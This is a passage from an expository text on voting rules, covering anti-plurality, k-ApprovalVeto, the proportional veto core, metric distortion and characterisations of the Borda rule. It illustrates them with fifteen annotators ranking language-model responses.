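If n people rank m options, there are n last places, or an average of n/m per option. The winner has the fewest last places, so it cannot have more than the average. An option that more than n/m people rank last therefore never wins. In the example, n/m is 5, so we can exclude A, which has 8 last places, without looking at B or C.

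This is a strength of the rule, because a fairly small minority can protect itself without anyone else's help. *Scoring rules*, a short note on the whole family, shows how much this power matters. It describes each rule, given one further condition, by the smallest coalition that can veto an option that everyone outside the coalition prefers.

The number of people needed to block an option also falls as options are added. In a group of fifteen, it takes more than half the people when there are two options, four people when there are five, and one person when there are sixteen, even if nobody's strength of feeling changes. Six people who find A slightly worse than B can block A as easily as six who find it unbearable, and the rankings don't show how strongly they feel.

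The rule also counts each person's ranking against only one option. Suppose the language model writes five nearly identical versions of A. The eight annotators who dislike A now split their last places among the five versions, perhaps 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. B still has 2 last places and C has 5, so the two versions of A with one last place each win. Near-copies hurt an option under the greatest-happiness rule, but here they help it by splitting its last places, so anyone who can add options can rescue an unpopular one by copying it.

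### Misreporting to escape the worst

Each person can rank only one option last, and may get a better result by putting something other than their true last choice there. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more options, a rule that returns a single winner and lets every option win for some profile is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship. The least-unhappiness rule is not strategy-proof either, but it does resist one kind of misreporting.

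Ikeda (2026) defines that kind of strategy-proofness in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*. For a person with a given honest ranking, a worst case is a set of reports from the others that gives that person the worst result an honest ballot can lead to. A rule is worst-case strategy-proof if, in every worst case, no false ballot would give the person a better result.

The idea is that people often know roughly what others will do, for example from opinion polls, and are most tempted to misreport when they expect a very bad outcome. Ikeda cites experiments on the Borda rule by Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe, in which participants with imperfect information misreported more often to avoid their worst outcome than to bring about a preferred one.

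Worst-case strategy-proofness is stricter than an earlier condition by Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill because it holds the others' reports fixed. The earlier condition compares the worst result of an honest ballot with the worst result of a false one, even if the two arise from different reports by the others. Most voting rules meet it when there are at least three people, including rules that people manipulate easily.

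Ikeda proves that the least-unhappiness rule, with ties settled by a fixed list of the options, is worst-case strategy-proof if and only if

n ≥ 2m − 1,

where n is again the number of people and m, at least three, the number of options. With three options this means five people.

A group of four shows what goes wrong below the limit. Suppose A wins all ties and B wins ties with C. One person ranks B>A>C, and the other three all rank C last. A and B tie with no last places, so A wins. A is the worst result this person can get from an honest ballot. For C to win, A and B would each need at least two last places, because C already has one from this person and loses ties. That would take four other people, and there are only three. But if this person puts A last instead of C, B wins.

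If there are five people, the other four can give A and B two last places each. C then wins with only one last place, which comes from this person. This person is now in the worst case and is helpless, because moving that last place to A or B would leave C with none. The same count gives the formula 2m − 1, since the others need two last places for each of the m − 1 rivals and the person in question adds one more.

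No other scoring rule with a fixed tie-break passes the test when n is at least m. The greatest-happiness rule fails among the fifteen annotators. A wins with 7 first places, the worst result for the two annotators who rank B>C>A. If ties go to C, either of them can make C win by putting it first, which gives C 7 as well. Ikeda shows that the Borda rule and the Dowdall rule, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 points and so on for successive places, fail for any number of people once there are three options.

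For a group of fifteen, the least-unhappiness rule therefore passes with up to eight options, but no scoring rule with a fixed tie-break passes with nine to fifteen options.

### When everyone tries to bury a rival

Under worst-case strategy-proofness, people can still often gain by misreporting when their worst option is not about to win. Suppose that in a different group of fifteen, seven people rank A>B>C and eight rank B>A>C. If everyone is honest, C has all 15 last places and A and B tie. If A wins the tie, any one of the eight could have made B win by putting A last.

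The seven have the same reason to put B last. If all fifteen people put their favourite's strongest rival last instead of C, A has 8 last places, B has 7 and C has none. C then wins, although everyone likes it least. No single person can change this by moving C back to last place, because C would still win with one last place.

The rule is worst-case strategy-proof here, since fifteen is more than five. This means only that a voter whose worst option is winning can't avoid it by changing their ballot. It doesn't stop an honest member of the eight from switching while A is winning, because A is not their worst option. If enough of them switch, they can together make C, their worst option, win, and then none of them can undo it alone.

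Misreporting can also backfire on a smaller scale. Among the original fifteen annotators, six rank C>B>A and would like C to beat B. If k of them put B last instead of A, then A has 8 − k last places, B has 2 + k and C still has 5. B still wins if fewer than three switch, all three responses tie if exactly three switch, and A, which all six like least, wins if more than three switch. People who coordinate badly may well get that last result, so the rule seems best suited to groups whose members have no strong reason to insincerely rank a competitor last.

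### Unanimous preferences and large majorities

Even with honest ballots, the rule can return an option that everyone ranks below another. If all fifteen annotators rank A>B>C, nobody ranks A or B last, so the rule returns both. The rule therefore violates unanimity, and even the weaker condition that applies only when everyone has the same favourite. If the group breaks ties with a fixed order that favours B, it chooses B alone, although everyone prefers A.

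A dominated option can tie with the option everyone prefers to it, but can never beat it. If everyone prefers A to B, nobody ranks A last, so B can at best match A's count of zero last places. The group can fix this failure by breaking ties on the number of second-to-last places, then third-to-last places, and so on. With this tie-break, A beats B whenever everyone prefers A.

The tie-break also helps when a new response is ranked last by everyone. Suppose the model adds a fourth response, D, which is gibberish, and all fifteen annotators rank it below the others. D takes every last place, so A, B and C tie at zero. The tie-break then compares their second-to-last places, which are the same as their old last places (8 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C), and B wins again. Anyone who wants to count last places in practice has good reason to add this tie-break, even though it means giving up single-agent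 expansion.

A tie-break cannot help a favourite that loses outright. Suppose fourteen people rank A>B>C and one ranks B>C>A. C has 14 last places, A has 1 and B has none, so B wins alone. One person's objection defeats the favourite of the other fourteen, and A would still lose however many more people ranked A>B>C. Among scoring rules, only the greatest-happiness rule always avoids this failure. Merlin credits this result to Dominique Lepelley.

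It's hard to justify letting one last place outweigh fourteen first places every time when we don't know how strongly each person feels. Some people might defend the result because B is nobody's worst option, and the fourteen may lose very little by getting their second choice while the one objector may dread A. But the same rankings also fit a case in which the fourteen lose a great deal and the objector barely cares. The greatest-happiness rule makes the opposite mistake with the original annotators, because it ignores the 8 last places for A.

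### More options than people

The rule also needs enough people to produce a decision. If fifteen people rank forty responses, they can put at most fifteen of them last, so at least twenty-five responses have no last places and tie for the win. In general, if there are m options and n people, with m greater than n, at least m − n options tie. Counting first places has less of this problem, because at most fifteen of the forty responses can have a first place, and all the others lose.

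When ties are this common, the tie-break largely determines the winner. Ikeda shows that if a fixed list settles ties and n is less than m − 1, some options can never win. For example, with fifteen people and forty responses, the winner is the first response on the list that nobody ranks last. Fifteen people can rule out at most fifteen responses, so the winner is always among the first sixteen on the list. None of the other twenty-four can win, even one that every annotator ranks first.

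A group can reduce the number of ties by letting each person put several options at the bottom. *Voting with Partial Orders* studies ballots on which people may leave some pairs of options uncompared. The bottom of such a ballot consists of the options the person does not prefer to anything. The simplest extension of the rule, which the paper calls Uniform Anti-Plurality, takes one point from every option at the bottom of a ballot and chooses the options that lose the fewest points. An annotator could reject the five worst of forty responses without ordering those five, and fifteen annotators could cast up to seventy-five rejections in total.

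The paper also allows versions in which an option loses more points when fewer others share the bottom with it, so a response named as the only worst loses more than one of five named as worst. But these rules can penalize a response simply because an annotator left it out. If an annotator says only that A is better than B and never compares C with either, C belongs to both the top and the bottom of that ballot. Uniform Anti-Plurality then takes a point from both B and C.

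## Combining first-place votes with vetoes

For the fifteen annotators, counting first places chooses A, which eight of them rank last, and counting last places chooses B, which only two rank first. Each method has a guarantee that the other lacks. Under first-place counting, an option always wins if more than half the group ranks it first, and under last-place counting, an option never wins if more than n/m people rank it last, where n is the number of people and m the number of options. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, point out that a group has to give up one of these guarantees if each ballot names a single option. Full rankings allow compromises between the two.

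Which protection matters more depends on the decision. In *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023) suggest that friends choosing a restaurant might favour vetoes, since one of them may be unable to eat the food. For a presidential election they lean towards first-place votes, because a winner whom a majority opposes could cause conflict. However, A's win shows that counting first-place votes can still elect such a winner.

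### Approvals first, then vetoes

k-ApprovalVeto is a family of rules, one for each whole number k from 1 to the number of options m. Each person has k approvals and k vetoes, and their ranking determines how they use them.

1. Everyone approves their top k options. An option's score is the number of people who approve it.
2. The group puts all nk vetoes in some order and processes them one at a time.
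3. A veto starts at the person's lowest-ranked remaining option. If that option's score is zero, the veto eliminates it and moves up to the next lowest. When the veto reaches an option with a positive score, it removes one point and ends.
4. Every option that remains after the last veto wins.

There are as many vetoes as points, so every score ends at zero. An option that loses its last point can still win if no one vetoes it again.

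With k = 1, the rule is Plurality Veto except in how it treats ties, since the original version always returned a single winner. The annotators' first-place votes give A 7 points, B 2 and C 6. Suppose every annotator has cast a veto except one of the eight who rank A last. Seven vetoes have reduced A to 0, two have reduced B to 0, and five have reduced C to 1. None of the three responses has been eliminated yet.

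If the last annotator ranks C>B>A, the veto eliminates A and then B before taking C's last point, so only C survives. If the last annotator ranks B>C>A, the veto eliminates A and takes C's last point without reaching B, so B and C tie.

The two cases have the same rankings and differ only in the order of the vetoes, so the rule violates anonymity. It also gives people a reason to care when they veto. Kizilkaya and Kempe remarked in 2023 that a person never gets a worse result by moving their veto to the very end.

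The 2025 paper studies the set of options that can win under some order, called the k-approval veto core. For the annotators with k = 1, this set contains B and C. A can't win under any order, because it has only seven points and the eight people who rank it last have one veto each.

The 2023 paper instead has everyone veto at once. Each person lowers the score of their last-ranked remaining option at a steady rate. When that score reaches zero, the option is eliminated and the person moves on to their next-lowest. The eight people who rank A last use up its 7 points after seven-eighths of the time, when B has 0.25 points left and C about 1.6. Six of the eight then start lowering B's score, which soon reaches zero, leaving C as the only winner.

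Simultaneous vetoes restore anonymity, and the rule is also neutral. With k = 1, it still violates unanimity. If one person ranks x>y>z>w and another ranks w>y>z>x, all four options tie, although both people prefer y to z. Kizilkaya and Kempe show that this violation can occur only when neither y nor z has any first-place votes. The rule also violates reinforcement, so it is not a scoring rule. In their example, a group of three chooses a, b, c and d, and a group of two chooses those four and e, but the merged group does not choose d.

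Raising k moves the result towards the count of last places. With k = 2, the annotators' scores are 7 for A, 13 for B and 10 for C. Simultaneous vetoes eliminate A and then C, so B wins alone, and the same happens with k = 3.

### The proportional veto core

When k = m, everyone approves everything, so each option starts with n points and only the vetoes matter. The possible winners are then the options in the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin defined in 1981. A group T blocks an option c if there is a set S of options that every member prefers to c, and

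|T|/n > 1 − |S|/m.

The core contains every option that no group blocks. With ten options, for example, just over 30% of the people can block an option if they all prefer the same seven options to it.

Eight of the fifteen annotators prefer both B and C to A. They are more than a third of the group, so they block A. Five annotators prefer both A and B to C, but they are exactly a third of the group, and blocking C takes more than a third. Eight prefer C to B, but they agree on only one better response, so they would need to be more than two-thirds of the group to block B. B and C are therefore both in the core.

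Under Moulin's definition, a group can block an option only if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that every option could be blocked if each member could have different alternatives in mind. Suppose one person ranks a>b>c and another ranks c>b>a. The first alone can block c, and the second alone can block a. If the two could also block b together because the first prefers a and the second prefers c, no option would be left. Under Moulin's definition b survives, since there is no option they both prefer to it.

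Moulin proved that the core is never empty, but it often contains many options. Ianovski and Kondratev, in *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), found that when many people rank the options at random, the core contains half of the options on average. A group still needs a procedure for choosing among them. Moulin proposed one in which people take turns vetoing options, and Peters, in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), showed that this procedure and Plurality Veto are the same rule with different starting scores.

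### How large a minority must be to protect itself

To compare values of k, Kizilkaya and Kempe define a measure of how well a rule protects groups that agree about the worst options. A group T solidly vetoes a set S if every member ranks all the options in S below all the others, in whatever order. An option c satisfies the ℓ-mutual minority criterion if it belongs to no set S that a group T solidly vetoes with

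|T|/n > |S|/ℓ.

The mutual minority protection of c is the largest ℓ for which c satisfies the criterion, and it ranges from 1 to m. At ℓ = 1 the criterion excludes nothing, and at ℓ = 2 it excludes only an option that more than half the people rank last. In the annotators' rankings, A has a protection of 1, and B and C have the maximum of 3.

Every option in the k-approval veto core has a protection of at least k. Each person gives an option at most one approval, so the options in S start with at most n|S| points in total. The group T has k|T| vetoes and uses them only on S while any option in S remains. If k|T| is greater than n|S|, T has more vetoes than S has points, so all of S is eliminated.

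The count is conservative when k is below m, because t people who share a last choice don't approve it, so it starts with at most n − t points. Their kt vetoes are enough to eliminate it whenever t/n is greater than 1/(k + 1). Under Plurality Veto, where k = 1, any group larger than half can therefore eliminate its shared last choice.

The criterion covers only groups that agree perfectly on which options belong at the bottom, and Kizilkaya and Kempe concede that real minorities rarely do. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, address this problem for procedures that return a full collective ranking. Reversing every ranking turns a group that wants to keep certain options out into one that wants to get them in. Micha and Kizilkaya prove that, under this reversal, a form of veto protection for sets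 of options is equivalent to a guarantee of places near the top. The group loses at most one guaranteed place for each outside option that disrupts its agreement, and no smaller uniform loss is always achievable.

### Welfare as distance

Giving minorities more protection lowers total welfare, but rankings alone don't show by how much. Metric distortion provides a measure by assuming that people and options are points in an unobservable space. The distance between a person and an option represents how bad the option is for that person, so people rank nearer options higher. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. A rule's metric distortion is the largest possible ratio between the total distance to its winner and the total distance to the best option, over all profiles and all spaces that fit the rankings.

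No deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) can guarantee a ratio below 3. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, illustrate this with two people who disagree about options a and b. Suppose the rule picks a. The person who prefers b may be standing at b, 2 units from a, while the person who prefers a stands halfway between them, 1 unit from each. The total distance is 3 for a and 1 for b, a ratio of 3. If the rule picks b, the mirror-image arrangement gives the same ratio.

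Plurality Veto achieves this bound. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, give a short proof. Let w be the winner and o the option with the smallest total distance. Every veto removes a point that came from someone's first-place vote, so we can pair each person v with the person v′ whose point v removed. Each person appears once as v and once as v′. Since w remains to the end, v ranks w at least as high as the option v vetoed, which is the favourite of v′. Writing d for distance and top(v′) for that favourite, we get

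d(v, w) ≤ d(v, top(v′)) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, v′) + d(v′, top(v′)) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(v′, o).

The middle step uses the triangle inequality, and the last holds because v′ is at least as close to their own favourite as to o. Summed over all n pairs, w's total distance is at most three times o's.

We can often say more about a particular profile. A lemma of Anshelevich and colleagues, which Kizilkaya and Kempe use, shows that if s of n people prefer w to the best option, w's total distance is at most 2n/s − 1 times the minimum. Eight annotators prefer C to A and eight prefer C to B, so C's ratio is at most 2.75. Only seven prefer A to either rival, so A's ratio is at most about 3.29. A reaches that limit if B and C are at the same point, the seven are halfway between that point and A, and the other eight are at that point. The totals are then 23 for A and 7 for C.

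Using chance lowers the expected ratio, which is 2 for a coin toss in the example with two people. Cai and colleagues prove that some randomised rule guarantees an expected ratio of at most 2.1248 in general, very close to the limit of 2.11264 that earlier work established.

Some rules use only the share of people who prefer one option to the other in each pair, and this loss of information weakens their guarantees. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, show that no deterministic rule of this kind can guarantee a distortion below 3.1828. The best rule they find guarantees about 3.83. A company that pools its annotators' comparisons into such shares therefore cannot guarantee a distortion of 3 unless it uses a randomized rule.

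Plurality Veto needs only a favourite and one veto from each person, but people must cast their vetoes in turn because each veto depends on the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues show that two rounds can achieve the same bound. Everyone first names a favourite, then ranks the options that somebody named. More rounds allow shorter rankings, but the bound weakens to 2r − 1 for r rounds.

### The price of a larger k

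Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that the metric distortion of the k-approval veto core is exactly

2·min(k + 1, m) − 1.

With ten options, the trade-off looks like this.

| k | Share of people who can always block a last choice they share | Metric distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1/2 | 3 |
| 2 | More than 1/3 | 5 |
| 4 | More than 1/5 | 9 |
| 9 | More than 1/10 | 19 |
| 10 | More than 1/10 | 19 |

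An example with three people and three options reaches the bound of 5 for k = 2. Suppose the people rank the options z>y>x, z>x>y and x>y>z. Each option gets two approvals and two vetoes, with both vetoes coming from the same person, so all three tie. But the two people who favour z may be exactly at z and 2 units from x and y, while the third person is 1 unit from every option. If x wins the tie, the total distance is 5, compared with 1 for z. Kizilkaya and Kempe don't know whether another rule could give minorities the same protection with a smaller bound.

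A total can hide a few people who do very badly. The first of two other measures instead uses one person's distance from the option, such as the median or the 90th percentile when people are ordered by that distance. Let α be that person's position as a fraction of the group. The distortion is at most 5 when α is at least k/(k + 1), and has no upper limit when α is smaller. No deterministic rule guarantees less than 5 for any α from 1/2 up to 1.

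To see why, suppose k = 2 and, in a different group of fifteen, nine people rank z first and six rank it last. The six have twelve vetoes, which exceed z's nine points, so z loses. If the nine are located at z and the six where the other two options are, the median person's distance is zero to z and positive to the winner.

The egalitarian measure is the distance between the option and the person farthest from it. Under this measure, the distortion is at most 3 for every k, which is again the best possible. So a larger k protects minorities better by the mutual minority criterion, but not by either of these distance measures. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this discrepancy unresolved and suggest that measuring minority protection by distance may need a subtler objective.

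The egalitarian bound is so easy to meet that it barely distinguishes good rules from bad ones. Suppose everyone is within distance D of the best option o, and at least one person prefers w to o. That person is within D of both, so w and o are at most 2D apart, and everyone is within 3D of w. Any one person's favourite meets this condition, so even a dictatorship has an egalitarian distortion of at most 3. The mutual minority criterion has a different weakness. Like the count of last places, it doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

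### Can distances describe how people judge responses?

Cai and colleagues defend the metric assumption by pointing out that the rule can be applied without knowing the space. A guarantee that holds in every space consistent with the rankings is evidence that a rule behaves reasonably, even if no particular space is a good model of people's opinions. Without the triangle inequality or some other restriction on utilities, no rule has a finite bound.

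The assumption is plausible when annotators disagree about something like a response's tone, length or political slant, but much less plausible when a response is dangerous for only some of them. Suppose a model writes two recipes, one with peanuts and one without. For fourteen annotators, the peanut recipe has a cost of 0 and the plain one has a cost of 0.1. The fifteenth is allergic, and for them the plain recipe has a cost of 0 and the peanut one has a cost of 100. For either value of k, k-ApprovalVeto chooses the peanut recipe, whose total cost of 100 is about 71 times the plain recipe's 1.4.

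These numbers cannot be distances. The allergic annotator is at distance 0 from the plain recipe, the plain recipe is 0.1 from each of the other annotators, and they are at distance 0 from the peanut recipe. By the triangle inequality, the allergic annotator can be at most 0.1 from the peanut recipe. The bound of 3 therefore depends on an assumption about how much strength of preference can differ between people, which can't be checked from the rankings. If a company suspects that a response could seriously harm a few people, it would do better to ask about the harm directly than to rely on their vetoes.

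## Adding up ranks: the Borda rule

Counting only first places or only last places ignores the rest of each person's ranking. In 1781 Borda suggested scoring every place on a scale with equal steps. With m options, a person's first choice earns m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. Each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so its total, called its Borda score, is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all people.

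Seven of the fifteen annotators prefer A to B and seven prefer A to C, so A scores 14. B scores 8 + 7 = 15 and C scores 8 + 8 = 16, so the Borda rule chooses C. (A majority also prefers C to each of the other two, but the Borda rule does not always choose such an option.) Counting first places favoured A and counting last places favoured B, so the three rules choose three different responses.

### How much is second place worth?

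All three rules are scoring rules. Merlin notes that adding the same constant to all the points, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which option wins. With three options, any scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for last can therefore be rewritten so that first place is worth 1, second place w and last place 0. The greatest-happiness rule has w = 0, the Borda rule has w = 1/2, and the least-unhappiness rule has w = 1.

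The annotators' totals are then 7 for A, 2 + 11w for B and 6 + 4w for C. A leads C when 7 > 6 + 4w, which means w < 1/4. A leads B until w reaches 5/11, but C has overtaken A by then. C leads B when 6 + 4w > 2 + 11w, which means w < 4/7.

| Value of second place | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | A |
| Between 1/4 and 4/7 | C |
| Above 4/7 | B |

The Dowdall rule gives 1, 1/2 and 1/3 points for first, second and third place. Subtracting 1/3 from each and multiplying by 3/2 gives 1, 1/4 and 0. A second-place score of 1/4 is exactly on a boundary, so A and C tie.

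The rankings do not determine w. Someone who had seen the fifteen rankings could choose w to make any of the three responses win, and could describe each choice as a reasonable view of how much second place should count. A group using a scoring rule therefore needs some other reason for its choice of points.

### From reinforcement to points

The main argument for using points is Young's theorem that scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Young published it for choice rules in 1975, two years after John Smith published a version for rules that return a full collective ranking.

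The idea behind Young's proof is geometric. By anonymity, we can describe a profile with three options by how many voters hold each of the six possible rankings, and treat these six numbers as a point in six-dimensional space. By reinforcement, if x wins in two groups, it also wins when they merge. Copying a group doesn't change its result, so x wins when the two groups are combined in any proportions. The region where x wins is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

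The boundary between two such regions is flat, so it has a linear equation. This means each person's ranking adds a fixed amount to x's lead over y. Neutrality makes these amounts depend on the options' places in the ranking, not their names, and continuity ensures that options tie on the boundary itself.

The four conditions don't require higher places to get more points. A rule that gives 0 points for first place and 2 for last satisfies them all, and so does the trivial rule that gives every place the same number of points. Theorists have to add further conditions to single out one scoring rule, and they have done so in many ways. Merlin cites a 1998 survey by Chebotarev and Shamis that lists more than forty characterisations of scoring rules.

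### Opposite rankings that cancel

Young showed in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness (a group of one gets its favourite) and cancellation. Cancellation means that all the options tie if, for every pair of options, equally many people prefer each to the other.

With three options, cancellation determines w. If one person ranks x>y>z and another ranks z>y>x, every pair is split one to one, so all three options must tie. Under a scoring rule, x and z each get 1 point and y gets 2w, so w = 1/2.

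Someone might object that y should beat x and z here because nobody ranks it last, or lose to them because nobody ranks it first. Anyone convinced by either argument will reject cancellation and want w to be above 1/2 in the first case or below 1/2 in the second. Cancellation appeals mainly to people who think that adding two exactly opposed rankings should not change the group's ranking.

In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981) proved a similar theorem for rules that return a full ranking. They replaced faithfulness with a form of monotonicity. If x is at least level with y, and one person then changes a comparison between x and some third option in x's favour, x must come strictly above y. They also let a person's comparisons form a cycle, as the results of a round-robin tournament can. Under their version of reinforcement, if two groups both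 place x at least level with y, the merged group does too, and it places x strictly higher if either group did.

The fifteen annotators illustrate the main step of the proof. Suppose a sixteenth annotator joins, who ranks A>B>C. The annotators now split eight to eight on every pair of responses, so by cancellation all three responses tie. The rule would give A>B>C for the newcomer alone. If it had placed A above C, or level with it, for the original fifteen, then by reinforcement it would have placed A strictly above C for all sixteen. But A and C tie for the sixteen, so the rule must have placed C above A for the fifteen. The same reasoning puts C above B and B above A, which gives the Borda ranking, C>B>A.

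This argument works for any two groups with the same net majorities on every pair. Adding the reverse of one group's comparisons to the other group produces a complete tie, so the two groups must have the same collective ranking. The rule can therefore depend only on net majorities.

Net majorities can form a circle, as with the three rankings x>y>z, y>z>x and z>x>y. These net majorities match the comparisons of a single person who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x leaves that person's comparisons unchanged, so by neutrality the three options tie. In general, if x has at least as many total wins as y, Nitzan and Rubinstein can redistribute the comparisons among people until x has at least as many wins as y in each person's list. The rule then ranks x at least as high as y for each person alone, and by reinforcement it does the same for the group.

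Monotonicity is needed because a rule that puts the option with the fewest wins at the top also satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and cancellation.

### A weaker independence condition

Young's theorems start from reinforcement, while Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, begins with Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which scoring rules violate. He thinks this condition is meant to stop one option from spoiling another's chances by splitting its support, which is a good purpose, but that it is stricter than that purpose requires.

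His replacement, modified independence, lets the collective order of x and y depend only on how each person orders them and how many options each person ranks between them. Suppose the two annotators who rank B>C>A move B to the bottom, giving C>A>B. They rank no response between C and A before or after the change, so modified independence requires the collective order of C and A to stay the same. Counting first places violates this, because A leads C by 7 to 6 before the change and trails by 7 to 8 after it. Under the Borda rule, C leads A by 16 to 14 before the change and by 18 to 16 after it.

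Among scoring rules for three options, again only the one with equal steps satisfies modified independence. A person who ranks x>y>z gives x a lead of 1 − w over y. If z moves to the top of that ranking, the lead becomes w, which equals 1 − w only if w = 1/2.

Maskin, however, proves without assuming a scoring rule that the Borda rule is the only continuous method that produces a collective ranking from every profile and satisfies anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, modified independence and ranking consistency. Ranking consistency is related to reinforcement but much weaker. It requires only that when separate groups all arrive at the same collective ranking without ties, the top option stays on top after the groups merge. Maskin finds that nearly every rule in the literature satisfies it, including many built on pairwise majorities, so modified independence is the condition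 that separates the Borda rule from its competitors.

Part of the proof needs only a large population in which each person holds one of three rankings, x>y>z, z>x>y or y>z>x. If a third of the people hold each ranking, the options tie by symmetry. The rankings x>y>z and z>x>y both put x directly above y, so by modified independence people can switch between them without affecting the collective order of x and y. Therefore x and y tie whenever exactly a third of the people rank y>z>x. By positive responsiveness, x comes above y if fewer than a third do, and y comes above x if more do.

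At the tie, two people put x one place above y for every person who puts y two places above x. The Borda rule gives one person's two-place gap the same weight as two people's one-place gaps. Maskin points out that this amounts to a comparison between people, although he doesn't mention one in any of his conditions.

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows why the full theorem needs ranking consistency. He constructs rules for three options that satisfy modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and unanimity. These rules agree with the Borda rule when everyone holds one of the three rankings in a circle, but differ from it on other profiles.

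Maskin also assumes a continuum of voters, so that exact ties are always possible, and he left open whether the theorem holds for finite groups. In *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, Barokas and Nitzan (2025) find that it does if continuity is replaced by a new condition that keeps the result from being too sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

### Do the options in between measure strength?

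Maskin defends modified independence by arguing that a ranking contains some evidence of intensity. The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that an observer has no advance information to distinguish the options x, y and z, so any assignment of utilities to them is as likely as the same utilities in a different order. If a person's utilities, from highest to lowest, are r, t and s, then x and y differ by r − s when z lies between them, but only by r − t when z is below both and by t − s when z is above both. On average, then, x and y are further apart when z is between them.

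With three options, the two smaller differences in utility always add up to the largest, so their average is half of it. If the utilities are 10, 1 and 0, for example, the smaller differences are 9 and 1, with an average of 5. An observer who is told only whether z lies between x and y should therefore expect the difference between x and y to be twice as large when it does, which is the Borda rule's exchange rate.

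But a ranking also shows whether z is above or below the other two, and this can matter a lot. Among the fifteen annotators, A has the largest total welfare if everyone values second place at a tenth of first place, and B does if everyone values it at nine-tenths. Exchangeability is compatible with both cases, and Maskin accepts that it doesn't reveal which of the two smaller differences is larger. Treating them as equal is only a guess, though a sensible one for someone with no idea which is larger.

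A second gap in the argument is that exchangeability relates one person's utilities for different options. It doesn't imply that a two-place difference in rank means as much to Ann as it does to Ben. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan describe scoring rules as assigning utilities of an arbitrary form that depends only on rank, and as assuming that everyone shares them. A defender of the Borda rule can reply, as with first-place counting, that the points are equal shares of power instead of amounts of welfare. That reply is coherent, but a defender who adopts it can no longer recommend the rule for detecting strong preferences.

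Critics of rank gaps also object that the number of options between x and y depends on which options happen to be on the list. Maskin gives an example in which 45% of voters rank x>z>y and 55% rank y>x>z. With a hundred voters, the Borda scores are 145 for x, 110 for y and 45 for z. If the 45 voters move z to the bottom, x still has 145 but y rises to 155 and wins. Maskin considers this reasonable because z's earlier position between x and y suggested that those voters saw a substantial difference between the two.

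If z had never been on the list, y would win by 55 to 45, even though x's supporters would feel the same about x and y. Their preference looked strong only because someone had nominated an option that they ranked between the two. With only two options, the Borda rule is the same as majority voting and does not reflect intensity.

How serious this is depends on where the list comes from. If a company draws three responses at random from the same language model, nobody can tell them apart in advance, so exchangeability is a fair assumption. The assumption fails if somebody who knows the annotators' tastes picks a response to widen a particular gap. Near-copies can also widen a gap by accident. This matters for reward models because their training often follows the Borda rule without anyone having chosen it.

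Voters can also widen a gap by misreporting. In *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, Blin argues that strategic voting is the strongest reason for Arrow's original condition, and that Condorcet already had this reason in mind. Among the fifteen annotators, two rank B>C>A and would like B to overtake C. If one of them reports B>A>C, C loses a point, A gains one, and all three responses tie at 15. If both do it, A wins with 16, though they like it least. Misreporting is safer for the five who rank A>B>C. If two of them put B first, B wins with 17 points instead of C, their last choice.

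Maskin accepts that people can manipulate rankings, but he thinks asking for utilities directly would be worse, because people would then have reason to exaggerate even with two options. If he is right, as he may well be, the Borda rule uses what little evidence of intensity is available. It is reliable in this only if the list of options is chosen without regard to the result and people rank honestly.

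### What each rule gives up

Nitzan and Nitzan try to settle the old dispute between Borda and the supporters of majority rule by measuring each rule's main drawback. Majority rule ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another, and the Borda rule sometimes overrides a majority. They compare these drawbacks whenever the two rules rank a pair of options differently.

Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but y has the higher Borda score. Write B(x) for the Borda score of x and N(x, y) for the number of people who prefer x to y. If the group follows the majority, the cost is the share of y's score that makes up its lead:

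(B(y) − B(x)) / B(y).

If the group follows the Borda rule instead, the cost is the majority's lead as a share of the majority:

(N(x, y) − N(y, x)) / N(x, y).

In one of their examples, six of eleven voters rank x first and t second out of five options, and the other five rank t first and x last. The Borda scores are 38 for t and 24 for x. The loss from following the majority is 14/38, or about 0.37, and the loss from following the Borda rule is 1/6, or about 0.17, so the Borda rule does better on this pair.

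Nitzan and Nitzan found the average costs by simulating 100,000 profiles for each combination of 3 to 10 options and selected odd numbers of voters from 3 to 51. They placed voters and options at random points in a box and had each voter prefer nearer options. They then did the same for majority rule and the plurality rule, using first-place counts in place of Borda scores.

| Ratio of average costs | Fifteen voters, three options | Range over all cases |
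|---|---|---|
| Borda rule to majority rule | 1.24 | 1.10 to 3.06 |
| Plurality rule to majority rule | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.75 |

A ratio above 1 means that majority rule does better. The paper concludes that the plurality rule is better than majority rule, which in turn is better than both the Borda rule and the least-unhappiness rule. Majority rule's advantage over the Borda rule grows with the number of options and generally shrinks with the number of voters. With three options and 51 voters, majority rule does better in only 53% of the cases where the two disagree. They disagree on only 2% to 10% of pairs.

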